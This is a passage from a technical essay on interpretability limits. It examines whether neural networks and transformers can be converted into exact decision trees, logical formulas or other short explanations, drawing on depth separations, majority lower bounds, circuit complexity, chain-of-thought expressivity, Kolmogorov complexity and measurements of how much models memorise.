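*g*(*x*) = 2ReLU(*x*) − 4ReLU(*x* − 1/2)

The graph of *g* looks like a tent, rising from 0 to 1 between 0 and 1/2 and falling back to 0 between 1/2 and 1. Applying *g* to its own output gives a graph with four straight pieces: 4*x* up to 1/4, 2 − 4*x* up to 1/2, 4*x* − 2 up to 3/4, and 4 − 4*x* up to 1. Each further application squeezes two copies of the previous graph into the same interval, which doubles the number of pieces. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) uses this repeated tent map to show how much a network can gain from more layers.

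Twenty repetitions take 40 units and produce 2²⁰ pieces, a little over a million. The unpruned tree has 2⁴⁰ leaves, about a trillion, so removing contradictory paths does help a great deal. But it can go no further than about a million. Each remaining leaf covers an interval of inputs, and no two leaves contain the same formula, so nobody can delete or merge any of them. Asking the questions in a different order would not help either, because a tree with linear formulas at its leaves needs at least one leaf per formula. (Telgarsky proves a stronger result: even sums of many trees with a constant at each leaf cannot approximate such a function unless they are exponentially large.)

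Pruning the tree to the leaves that training examples reach works worse. With 5,000 examples, the number Aytekin used for *x*², the pruned tree would give no output on more than 99.5% of the interval.

The network is still easy to understand, because "apply *g* twenty times" describes it completely. As with counting brackets, a few lines of code can do the job, while a tree has to list every case. The size of a network's tree is therefore poor evidence of how hard the network is to understand in some other form.

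### How many pieces trained networks have

The repeated tent map is an artificial and fragile example. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added slight random noise to the weights of a network of this kind, and most of its pieces disappeared. According to *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), a tent of half the height or less gains no new pieces when it is repeated and only becomes flatter. The same paper shows that the full tent map requires weights whose overall size, by a standard measure, grows exponentially with the number of repetitions, and training seems unlikely to arrive at such weights by accident.

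Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. They drew straight lines through the space of possible images and counted how many of a network's pieces each line crossed. Before training, the count was about equal to the number of units. During training it dipped slightly and recovered, staying close to that number throughout. The count stays this low because a random unit with weights of moderate size switches on or off only a few times along a line. The number of pieces would grow exponentially only if the units in each new layer switched in almost every piece made by the earlier layers.

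In a second paper, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extended this to more dimensions. An activation pattern is one complete set of on-or-off answers for all the units, so the number of patterns that actually occur is the number of leaves left after removing contradictory paths. They proved that, under mild assumptions about the weights, the average number per unit of volume is at most

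(*T* · *N*)^*n* / *n*!

where *N* is the number of units, *n* the number of inputs (no larger than *N*) and *T* a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula. A network with 96 units in three layers and two inputs should have about 96²/2 = 4,608 patterns, compared with 2⁹⁶ leaves in the unpruned tree. Before training, such networks had about that many. Hanin and Rolnick then trained them to memorise random labels for random points, a task that rewards having many pieces, and the number grew by only a small factor.

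Later results for small examples are consistent with this. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes two randomly initialised networks with two inputs each. The first has 20 hidden units in two layers and 114 linear pieces, but its unpruned tree would have about one million leaves. The second has 25 hidden units in five layers and 110 linear pieces, but its unpruned tree would have about 34 million leaves.

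These results look like a vindication of Aytekin's reply, but they depend on the number of inputs. In a single layer, *m* units in general position divide the space of *n* inputs into

C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *n*)

regions, where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* units out of *m*. For 64 units this gives 65 regions with one input and 2,081 with two. With 64 inputs or more it gives 2⁶⁴, so every combination of answers occurs. Removing contradictory paths from Aytekin's example of 64 filters would then remove nothing. The bound in Hanin and Rolnick's theorem behaves in the same way. Once the inputs outnumber the units, it becomes 2^*N*, which is no restriction.

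So a digit network with three layers of 32 units can have about 96 pieces along a line, while its first layer alone divides the full 784-dimensional space into 2³² regions, or over four billion. Chang and colleagues prove that their trees grow only polynomially with the network's width, but the exponent is the number of inputs multiplied by the number of layers. That is manageable when the input is two numbers describing a car, but not when it is one of Gaperon's vectors of 4,096 numbers.

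One reasonable argument for pruning is that real images occupy a tiny part of the 784-dimensional space. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) mentions work by Tiwari and Konidaris that applies Hanin and Rolnick's results to data on lower-dimensional surfaces. But a tree that covers only such a surface is exact only there, and building it requires first specifying where the surface is.

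### Where the construction stops for a transformer

The results so far concern networks whose units add up weighted inputs and apply ReLU or a similar function. Aytekin extends the argument to convolutional and recurrent networks, skip connections and normalization, but does not discuss attention. Seidel and Borghoff (2025) restrict their method in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* to feedforward and convolutional networks.

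Attention breaks the construction because it multiplies mixing weights that depend on the input by values that also depend on the input. Consider one head and two tokens, each represented by a single number: 0 for the first token and *x* for the second. Suppose that the query, key and value are all equal to that number. At the second token, the scores are 0 and *x*², so the head's output is

*x* · exp(*x*²) / (1 + exp(*x*²))

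For *x* = 1 this is about 0.73, and for *x* = 2 it is about 1.96, well over twice as much. The graph has no straight stretch, so no finite set of linear formulas reproduces it.

A head with fixed mixing weights would be linear. But if the tree treated those weights as answers, like the ones and zeros of the ReLU units, it would need a branch for every value a weight can take between 0 and 1, instead of the two branches a ReLU unit needs.

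Another option is to allow more complicated formulas. Villani and McBurney show that multiplying the outputs of two layers produces formulas containing products of inputs. This would cover the multiplications in attention, but not the exponentials or the division. Further kinds of formula could be added, but allowing any formula at all would make the conversion pointless, because a tree with a single leaf containing the entire transformer would then qualify.

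Normalization causes a similar problem. Aytekin calls the popular kinds linear and merges them into the neighbouring weights after training. That works for batch normalization, which divides by fixed numbers once training is over. Many transformers, including OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), instead use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The vector (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). Doubling the vector to (2, 6) still gives (−1, 1), whereas a linear function's output would double.

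Feed-forward units with a smooth activation function, like those in GPT-2, are also a problem. Aytekin treats a smooth curve as having infinitely many linear pieces, so a single unit gives the tree infinitely many branches, which he concedes "might not be a useful result". His claim about "any activation function" therefore holds only if infinite trees count. He suggests replacing the curve with a few straight pieces to keep the tree finite, but the tree then only approximates the original network.

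### The exact tree that does exist

A transformer could still have an exact tree. The construction fails because it covers every vector of real numbers, most of which a language model never receives. The model's input is text of limited length, made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible inputs is finite.

That is enough to build a simple tree. The first question is "What is the first token?", with one branch for every token in the vocabulary. The next is "What is the second token?", and so on, with an extra branch at each step for texts that end there. Each leaf holds the model's next-token probabilities for the text that leads to it. The tree agrees with the model on every input, whether or not the model uses attention, layer normalization or smooth activation functions.

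GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads at most 1,024 of them at a time. The number of full-length texts is

50,257^1,024 ≈ 10^4,814

and shorter texts add almost nothing to this. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Someone who had the tree could still find one prediction in about 17 minutes, at one question per second, and each question would be perfectly clear. So the tree passes Lipton's test for a single prediction.

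This tree is also useless as an explanation because it is a lookup table. Any program that assigns next-token probabilities after the same texts, whether its predictions are good or bad, has a tree of exactly the same shape. Only the numbers at the leaves differ, and the only way to fill them in is to run the model on every text.

Even so, this tree shows that an exact rewrite exists. The claim that a transformer cannot be rewritten as a decision tree can therefore be true only if it means that every exact tree is too large. This tree's 10^4,814 leaves do not establish that, because a tree with better questions might need far fewer.

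## Size proofs: why a tree for a transformer cannot be small

A proof that covers every tree, not just the lookup tree, needs a task that a transformer can do but that requires a large tree, whatever order the tree runs its tests in. Finding the more frequent of two symbols is such a task for trees that test one token at a time.

### Majority with one attention head

Take a text of *n* symbols, each of them *a* or *b*, where *n* is odd so that there can be no tie. A single attention head is enough to find the majority. If its queries and keys are the same at every position, all the scores are equal and every mixing weight is 1/*n*. If its value is +1 for *a* and −1 for *b*, the head's output is

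(number of *a*'s − number of *b*'s) / *n*

For "aabab" this is 1/5, and a positive number means that *a* has won. The same few parameters work for texts of any length.

In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) treat such uniform attention as a basic building block for counting and voting. It fails only when the number of tokens *n* is so large that the computer rounds each token's weight, 1/*n*, to zero. They calculate that the 16-bit format bfloat16 allows uniform attention over about 10^42 tokens, and an 8-bit format over about 2,048. Small transformers can also learn a task of this kind through training, and researchers have extracted from one of them a three-line program that finds the most frequent symbol.

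### The smallest possible tree

Now consider a tree that reads one symbol per question. Suppose one of its leaves outputs *a* after the tree has read at most (*n* − 1)/2 *a*'s. Take a text that reaches this leaf and change every unread symbol to *b*. The new text reaches the same leaf because the tree did not read the changed symbols, but *b* is now in the majority, so the output is wrong. A leaf can therefore output *a* only after the tree has read at least (*n* + 1)/2 *a*'s, and the same is true for *b*.

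All the texts that reach a given leaf therefore agree in at least (*n* + 1)/2 positions. At most (*n* − 1)/2 positions are free to vary, so the leaf covers at most 2^((*n*−1)/2) texts. Since there are 2^*n* texts altogether, the tree needs at least

2^*n* / 2^((*n*−1)/2) = 2^((*n*+1)/2)

leaves. For *n* = 101 this is 2⁵¹, or about 2 × 10^15.

The true minimum is far higher. For a text with 51 *a*'s and 50 *b*'s, the tree must read all 51 *a*'s before it reaches a leaf. Their positions determine the whole text, so no two of these texts share a leaf. There are about 2 × 10^29 of them, and as many again in which *b* wins by one, so every tree has at least about 4 × 10^29 leaves. A tree that reads from left to right and stops when one symbol has occurred 51 times has the same number of leaves, so the bound cannot be improved. For *n* = 3, the corresponding tree stops when one symbol has occurred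 twice, and it has six leaves, for texts beginning aa, aba, abb, baa, bab and bb.

Rewriting the tree as a set of rules does not help if each rule has to be true on its own. A rule that concludes *a* must check that at least 51 positions hold *a*, so it applies to at most one of the texts in which *a* wins 51 to 50. Even with "otherwise *b*" as a default, the set needs about 2 × 10^29 rules.

The result also applies to any language model that can do the task. Suppose a model always answers correctly when a prompt lists 101 letters and asks which letter is more frequent. Fixing the prompt's wording in the model's tree leaves a tree for majority, so the whole tree is at least as large. An actual chatbot may well get some close counts wrong, and then the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But the proof does show that no method can turn every transformer into a small exact tree of this kind.

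### Carrying a count

The tree is so large because its branches can't share questions. After 50 symbols, 25 of them *a*, the rest of the task is the same whatever order they came in. Yet the tree has a separate copy of the remaining questions for each order, about 126 trillion copies.

A decision diagram can merge them, so it needs one question node for each combination of the number of symbols read and the number of those that were *a*. There is one node before the first symbol, two before the second, and so on up to 101 before the last, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 = 5,151. Stopping as soon as one symbol has occurred 51 times reduces this to 2,601.

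Kumano and Akutsu (2022), in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams*, make the same comparison for parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string is odd. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a tree must read every bit on every path and needs 2^*n* leaves for a string of *n* bits. A binary decision diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs about two nodes per bit. A three-layer network needs a number of units proportional to *n*.

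A tree equivalent to a given network may need astronomically many leaves, but Kumano and Akutsu show that every decision tree has an equivalent three-layer network whose size is proportional to that of the tree. The units of the first layer check the conditions in the tree. The second layer has a unit for each leaf, which switches on only if every condition on the path to that leaf holds. The third layer adds up the leaves for each possible output.

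### Questions about many symbols at once

An oblique tree needs only one question to find the majority, just as it did to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The sizes grow very differently as the text gets longer:

| Length of text | Leaves of the smallest ordinary tree | Question nodes of a diagram that carries a count | Questions of an oblique tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 924 | 66 | 1 |
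| 101 | about 4 × 10^29 | 5,151 | 1 |
| 1,001 | about 10^300 | 501,501 | 1 |

The oblique tree is this small because its only question performs the attention head's computation. The computation is no simpler, although the question happens to be readable in this case.

Some kinds of richer questions can barely shorten the longest path. Suppose each question could ask whether the number of *a*'s in any chosen group of positions is odd. Chistopolskaya and Podolskii (2018), in *Parity Decision Tree Complexity is Greater Than Granularity*, prove that the longest path for majority still has *n* − B(*n*) + 1 questions, where B(*n*) is the number of ones when *n* is written in binary. For *n* = 101, which is 1100101 in binary, that makes 98 questions, compared with 101 for an ordinary tree.

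Questions about weighted sums make trees much more powerful. According to *Power of Decision Trees with Monotone Queries* (2023), trees of moderate size with such questions can solve the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. But a transformer with two layers can compute functions that no such tree of moderate size can.

A two-layer transformer can decide whether two texts of *n* symbols each differ in more than half of their positions. In the first layer, a head fetches the symbol at the matching position of the other text, and a feed-forward unit marks whether the two symbols differ. A head in the second layer averages the marks. A linear decision list is an oblique tree in which one of the two answers to every question leads straight to an output. *Lower bounds for linear decision lists* (Chattopadhyay, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) proves that for large *n*, any such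 list for this task has at least 2^(0.18*n*) entries. The paper credits Gröger, Turán and Vatan with earlier bounds of this type for another function. Those bounds also cover oblique trees with limited branching.

The main step of their proof works for oblique trees of any shape. Each question in such a tree adds a score for the first text to a score for the second and compares the sum with a threshold. We rank all possible first texts by score, and all possible second texts the same way. Suppose that a third of the tree's leaves lie below the answer "yes". We then test the pair made up of the lowest-scoring text in the top third of each ranking. If the answer for this pair is "yes", it is "yes" for every pair from the two top thirds. If it is "no", it is "no" for every pair from the remaining two thirds of each ranking. Either way, the share of each ranking that stays together is at least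 as large as the share of the tree's leaves below that answer.

Repeating this at each question leads to a single leaf. If the tree has *s* leaves, there is a group of at least one in *s* of the first texts and a group of at least one in *s* of the second texts such that every pairing between the groups reaches that leaf and gets the same output. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that for this task, two such groups can't both contain more than about 2^(0.82*n*) of the 2^*n* possible texts. So *s* must be at least about 2^(0.18*n*), or roughly 10^54 for texts of 1,000 symbols.

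### Whether an approximate tree would do

Even a tree that only has to be nearly always right is hard to build for random texts. Suppose that each symbol is independently *a* or *b* with equal probability, and that a tree reads a fixed 90% of the symbols and outputs the majority among them. No other 90% would do better, because the symbols are interchangeable.

Count each *a* as +1 and each *b* as −1. Let *S* be the sum over the symbols that the tree reads and *T* the sum over all of them. The tree is wrong when *S* and *T* have opposite signs. For large *n* both sums are approximately normally distributed, with a correlation of √0.9. Two such variables behave like the position of a random point in a plane, measured along two lines that meet at an angle of arccos(√0.9), or about 18.4 degrees, when the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The signs differ if the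 point falls into one of two opposite wedges of 18.4 degrees each, so

probability of error = arccos(√0.9) / π ≈ 0.10

A tree that leaves out a tenth of the symbols therefore gets about a tenth of the answers wrong. To get only 1% wrong, it has to read about 99.9% of the symbols.

This limits small trees too, even if they choose which symbol to read next. A random text reaches a leaf *d* questions deep with probability 1 in 2^*d*. In a tree with a million leaves, fewer than one text in 2,000 gets beyond 30 questions. So the tree has to decide nearly all texts of 101 symbols from 30 symbols or fewer, and it gets about three in ten wrong. A tree with a trillion leaves would still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

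The calculation assumes that symbols are independent and equally frequent, which isn't true of real text. Suppose instead that one symbol, sometimes *a* and sometimes *b*, makes up about 80% of each text. A tree with 252 leaves, which reads at most nine symbols, is then wrong only about 2% of the time. Many judgements about real text are probably more like this, since a few words of a film review often reveal whether the reviewer liked the film. But the tree would be this accurate only when one symbol clearly dominates. It would do badly on a list of votes in a close election, where people are most likely to care about the count.

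### Transformers among the classes of computation

Majority also helps place transformers among the standard models of computation. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare them with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn several bits into one. The class AC⁰ contains the tasks that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can do with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. The class TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. Any task that a tree of polynomial size can do is in AC⁰, because the tree can be written as an OR of its paths, each an AND of conditions. Majority is provably outside AC⁰, so no such tree can compute it, and adding a few levels of rules that build on other rules would still not be enough.

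Transformers fit this scheme because they have a fixed number of layers, and small connected circuits can replace the parts of each layer. With a fixed number of bits per number, a transformer that answers at once can only do tasks in AC⁰. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length, its tasks lie in TC⁰, because averaging *n* numbers takes majority gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta call both results essentially tight, as long as the vectors may get longer with the text.

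Every problem in TC⁰ can be solved with memory that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. A machine with so little memory has only polynomially many possible states, and each state can serve as a node of a decision diagram. So every transformer of this type has a diagram of polynomial size, if a path may read the same token more than once. In theory that is a great improvement on a tree, but a diagram of polynomial size can still be too large to use in practice. If the number of nodes grew as the tenth power of the length, a text of 1,000 tokens would need 10^30 nodes.

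The same survey warns that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of tasks a computer can do in polynomial time. Many claims about what transformers cannot do therefore rest on widely believed but unproved conjectures, unlike the size bounds for trees.

### A formula for every transformer

Merrill and Sabharwal found an exact form that stays the same size however long the text gets. It is a formula in first-order logic, whose variables *i*, *j* and so on stand for positions in the text. A statement such as a(*i*) means that position *i* holds the symbol *a*. The usual quantifiers are ∃*i* ("for some position") and ∀*i* ("for every position"), and a third, M*i*, means "for at least half of the positions". The task that takes a tree 4 × 10^29 leaves then becomes

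M*i*. a(*i*)

A longer example of theirs describes texts in which a run of *a*'s is followed by a run of *b*'s of the same length:

M*i*. a(*i*) ∧ M*j*. b(*j*) ∧ ¬∃*k*, *l*. (a(*k*) ∧ b(*l*) ∧ *l* < *k*)

At least half of the positions hold *a*, at least half hold *b*, and no *b* comes before an *a*. This is true of "aaaabbbb" and false of "aaabbbbb".

Their theorem covers every transformer that gives a yes-or-no answer, has fixed parameters and calculates with a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. For each such transformer, a single formula of this logic gives the same answer on every text of every length. Models that choose a token need several formulas. The proof first shows that circuits with majority gates can compute the embedding, attention, feed-forward and output components. It then joins these circuits and shows that a short algorithm can determine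 the wiring for any length of text. By a theorem from 1990, every family of circuits with such an algorithm has an equivalent formula.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that each part of a formula is a condition on the input, as in a decision tree, while the parts of a network pass on vectors with no such meaning. They suggest that this could make translated models easier to interpret, but they call the idea speculation and did not translate a trained model. Their proof gives little reason to expect an interpretable result. It simulates the transformer bit by bit, with the weights built in as constants. A typical condition would be that a certain binary digit of a certain vector entry in layer 12 is 1, written out in terms of all the tokens that affect it. The condition would also have to reproduce the rounding at every addition.

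One of their corollaries shows how little an exact translation can explain. For any input, the whole transformer's answer equals one binary digit of the result of dividing one whole number by another. Simple logical formulas define both numbers and the position of the digit. Explaining the model's answer would still require explaining why the two numbers have the values they do, which is as hard as the original problem.

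Other familiar forms are sometimes much longer than the transformer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers whose calculations use a fixed number of bits and whose heads each attend to a single position. It constructs small transformers that accept a text only if it writes out a count correctly, each entry one higher than the last, up to about 2^(2^*N*). The transformer's size grows only polynomially with *N*, but for *N* = 7 the count goes beyond 10^38. If an automaton accepts at least one text, it accepts one with fewer symbols than it has states, so an equivalent automaton needs more states than the count has steps. Equivalent formulas of temporal logic, which describe a text with words such as "since" and "until", can be exponentially larger than the transformer.

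Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that an equivalent automaton or temporal formula always exists and never needs to be larger than these sizes. However, checking whether two such transformers agree on all texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it takes memory exponential in their size. Even a correct conversion could therefore be impossible to verify in practice. Trained transformers may be easier to check than these constructed ones.

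### Writing out intermediate text

The translation into logic does not cover a model that writes tokens and then reads them back, as chatbots do when they reason step by step. Doing so can let the model compute more. Suppose a text lists a series of swaps, each between two of five cups. An automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can track their order. If a standard conjecture about circuits is correct, no transformer that must answer without writing intermediate steps can do this for lists of every length. A transformer that writes down the new order after each swap can, because each step then depends only on the last order and the next swap.

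Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how the computational power a transformer gains from intermediate tokens depends on their number. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little or nothing. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any finite automaton. If it grows polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems in PTIME. These constructions assume idealised attention, in which each head spreads its weight equally over the tokens it selects, and a slightly more general form of layer normalisation than usual.

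To solve every problem in PTIME, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each intermediate token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current tape symbol, the transformer needs the sum of the recorded moves, which gives the machine's position, and then looks for the last step at which the machine was there. But uniform attention computes averages rather than sums, so position 4 appears as 4/10 at step 10 and as 4/20 at step 20. The transformer therefore also keeps 1/10 and 1/20. The pairs (4/10, 1/10) and (4/20, 1/20) point in the same direction, and layer normalization removes the difference in their lengths, so an attention head can match them.

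Transformers can do more when they are allowed more steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable number of steps *r*, at least as large as the length of the input, transformers with about *r*^1.01 steps can do tasks that transformers with about *r* steps cannot, and the exponent can be any number above 1. Unlike the claim about the cups, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, because it builds on a classical theorem that computers can do strictly more when they have more time.

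Intermediate text can make a model easier to convert into a tree. Suppose a model finds the majority among 101 symbols by writing down, after each one, how many it has read and how many were *a*. A tree for the next step then needs only the latest note and the next symbol. There are 5,151 possible notes and two possible symbols, so about 10,300 leaves are enough, and running the tree 101 times gives the answer. The written count lets the tree treat all sequences with the same count as one case, as merged paths do in the diagram. But this tree explains the model's answer only if the model relies on its notes.

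## Theory of short descriptions: limits on any form of explanation

A decision tree that tests one symbol at a time must be astronomically large to find the majority among 101 symbols, but one line of instructions is enough to say that you count the *a*'s and check whether there are more than 50. Ruling out short explanations of every form therefore requires a measure of length that doesn't depend on the form.

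### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on every input. Trees, rule sets, automata and logical formulas are easy to write as programs, so none of them can be much shorter than the shortest program for the same function. The programming language makes little difference, because a program in one language can run in another with an interpreter of fixed length.

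A very short program can output a table of a million zeros, but almost certainly no very short program can output a table that records a million coin flips. There are 2^1,000,000 possible tables and fewer than 2^999,980 programs of under 999,980 bits, so less than one table in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

No general method can calculate a function's Kolmogorov complexity, and for a large language model researchers have only upper limits. One is the combined length of the weights and the short program that runs them. The training recipe gives a very short description of AlphaZero, but for a language model it would have to include the training text, which can be much larger than the weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model whose 8 billion parameters take up around 32 gigabytes and whose training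 text takes up around 7 terabytes.

### What Rao's theorems establish

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to study how closely a short explanation can match a model. An explanation here is any function that approximates the model, and it counts as interpretable if its complexity is below a chosen number of bits. Its error can be either the average over a distribution of inputs or the worst case over all inputs.

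According to Rao's "complexity gap theorem", any explanation significantly shorter than the model's shortest program must differ from the model on at least one input. This follows from the definition of the shortest program, because an explanation that agreed with the model on every input would itself be a shorter program for the model. The theorem therefore applies to every form of explanation, but it guarantees only a single error, which may be on an unimportant input.

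Suppose a model correctly finds the majority among 101 symbols except on 1,000 randomly chosen texts, where it gives the opposite answer. An exact description of the model has to identify those texts, which takes about 92,000 bits. The majority rule alone takes a few hundred bits to describe and fails to predict the model's answer on fewer than one text in 10^27. The rule is the better explanation for most purposes, but not if somebody planted the exceptions, as the Turing Institute's team did with its keyword.

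Rao also claims that an explanation with no error must be as long as the model's shortest program. This is true for worst-case error, but it can fail for average error if some inputs never occur, because the explanation can then give any answer on those inputs. For example, the exact rules for one of the Breakout networks cover only boards that can occur in play.

Another theorem concerns functions that assign a random yes or no to each of 2^*n* inputs. Rao states that, for nearly all such functions, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because a shorter explanation can copy three quarters of the table and, for the remaining inputs, always give whichever answer is more common among them. It is then wrong on at most half of the remaining quarter, which is an eighth of all inputs.

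Rao's proof applies to explanations of a random table that are up to about 18% of the table's length. With 20-bit inputs, the table has about a million entries, and every explanation shorter than roughly 189,000 bits gets at least a quarter of them wrong. But a language model isn't a random table, since it can make sensible predictions about text it has never seen.

Rao's other bounds concern smooth functions, whose output can change only by a limited amount when the input moves a given distance. Such a function can be described by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and recording one value for each. If the output changes by at most the distance moved and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, this takes 64 cubes for two inputs between 0 and 1, but about 10^12 cubes for ten. Some smooth functions need descriptions that grow like this, but others, such as constant functions, do not. A large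 number of inputs therefore does not by itself make a model hard to explain.

An explanation of how a model behaves near a single input can be much shorter than a global explanation. If the output hardly changes in that neighbourhood, one number is enough. Rao claims that for larger neighbourhoods the length grows only with the logarithm of the radius, but the proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions and leaves out the bits needed to record a value for each. If the neighbourhood is the whole space, the local explanation is a global one, so it can't be any shorter.

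Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The complexity gap theorem alone doesn't support this, because it guarantees only that a short explanation will be wrong on at least one input, and one wrong answer among all possible texts would be negligible by most standards. One would also have to show that the explanation is wrong on inputs that matter.

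### How much a model stores

Questions about facts are inputs of this kind. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can hold by training models on biographies of invented people. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so that knowing one fact doesn't help in guessing another. Each person's facts, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits of information. The researchers used the probabilities that a trained model gave to the right answers to calculate how many bits its weights must contain.

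Their models had between 1 million and 0.5 billion parameters and learned facts about between 10,000 and 10 million people. When the training text presented every fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 presentations, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training, the models could answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", so they had not just memorised sentences. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training lost almost none of the stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

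Morris and colleagues trained models on meaningless strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits a compression program needs to encode it with the model's help, and they count the bits saved as what the model has memorised. As the number of training strings increased, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. On average, the models stored about 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter had 16 bits and 3.8 when it had 32. Morris and colleagues regard these figures as lower limits, since training may not find the best possible weights.

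The number of bits a model can memorise per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter for transformers that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured small sets of extra weights added to already trained language models. Its highest measurement was 2 bits per parameter, which may be below the true capacity.

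In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that a transformer's storage capacity grows in proportion to its number of parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the narrowest model that learned them all. The width of that model grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They argue that earlier experiments trained too briefly and tried too few settings.

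But they count the embedding table separately, which holds a vector for every entity and, in their experiments, grows along with the facts. If all parameters count, storage can't grow faster than the number of parameters, because a model with *P* parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16*P*) possible settings and can't tell apart more sets of facts than that. The result therefore probably bears more on where a transformer can keep its facts than on how many bits fit into it.

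A model with a billion parameters can store 2 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, which is enough for about 40 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. A printed table of these people, with one per line and 50 lines per page, would have about 800,000 pages.

Any program that answers every question about these people correctly must contain nearly all of those bits, whatever its form, because random data can't be compressed. If it left out half the people, it would have to guess the answers about them. This limit is much more serious than the one from the complexity gap theorem, because the errors fall on ordinary questions.

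It is unclear how much of its capacity a real language model uses for facts. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until their capacity is full, then start to learn patterns that apply to many passages. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can store less about facts when their training data also contains useless text. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training tokens, the models stored only a twentieth as much about facts they had seen 100 times.

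### Whether facts and procedure separate

The main reply to the argument from storage is that nobody needs to read all the facts. A program that answers questions about the invented people could be very simple:

```
find the name and the attribute in the question
look up the value in the table
put the value into the answer
```

The table would still fill 800,000 pages, but a person could understand how the program works without reading them, just as people can use a telephone directory without knowing the numbers in it. Lillicrap and Kording's demand for a compact description would then apply only to the three lines.

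*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains a measure of this distinction that computer scientists call sophistication. (ARC, the Alignment Research Center, looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do.) A description is split into a program that captures the structure and a remainder that looks random, and sophistication is the length of the program alone. A random string has high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no sophistication, because the only important fact about it is that it is random. A model that has learned only random biographies may likewise have a simple structure and a long remainder.

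Nobody knows whether this is true of a large language model. Much of what such a model learns consists of associations rather than clean facts or general procedures. For example, it learns that "pie" goes with "grandma" and that a joke is out of place in a letter of condolence. If the model has billions of these associations and combines thousands of them for every token, listing them in a table won't make its answers much easier to follow.

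If facts and procedures are different resources, it should be possible to increase one without the other. Looped transformers can test this because they run the same layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the biography experiment with such models. Looping did not raise their storage capacity, but it helped with a task that required them to work with stored knowledge. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites another experiment in which looping helped more with reasoning than with memorisation.

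In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), looping improved mathematical reasoning but did little for commonsense questions that depend on stored knowledge. Adding memory to the looped models narrowed that gap. The paper leaves open whether the same would happen in models with many billions of parameters.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same separation in released models. Li tested 93 models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. The logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. At a given size, newer models did not score measurably higher than older ones, although newer models have improved rapidly on general benchmarks. Li concludes that better training can fit reasoning, but not facts, into fewer parameters.

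Li's choice of questions weakens this evidence. Li dropped any question that a less capable reference model answered correctly but a more capable one did not, which makes scores more likely to rise with model size. This selection doesn't explain the lack of improvement over time as easily.

Even if these results hold up, they show only that facts and skills respond differently to size and computation. The procedure could shrink every year and still occupy billions of parameters. A network also need not store its facts in a separate place. Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward units, which many researchers think store a transformer's facts, and the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter with enough training.

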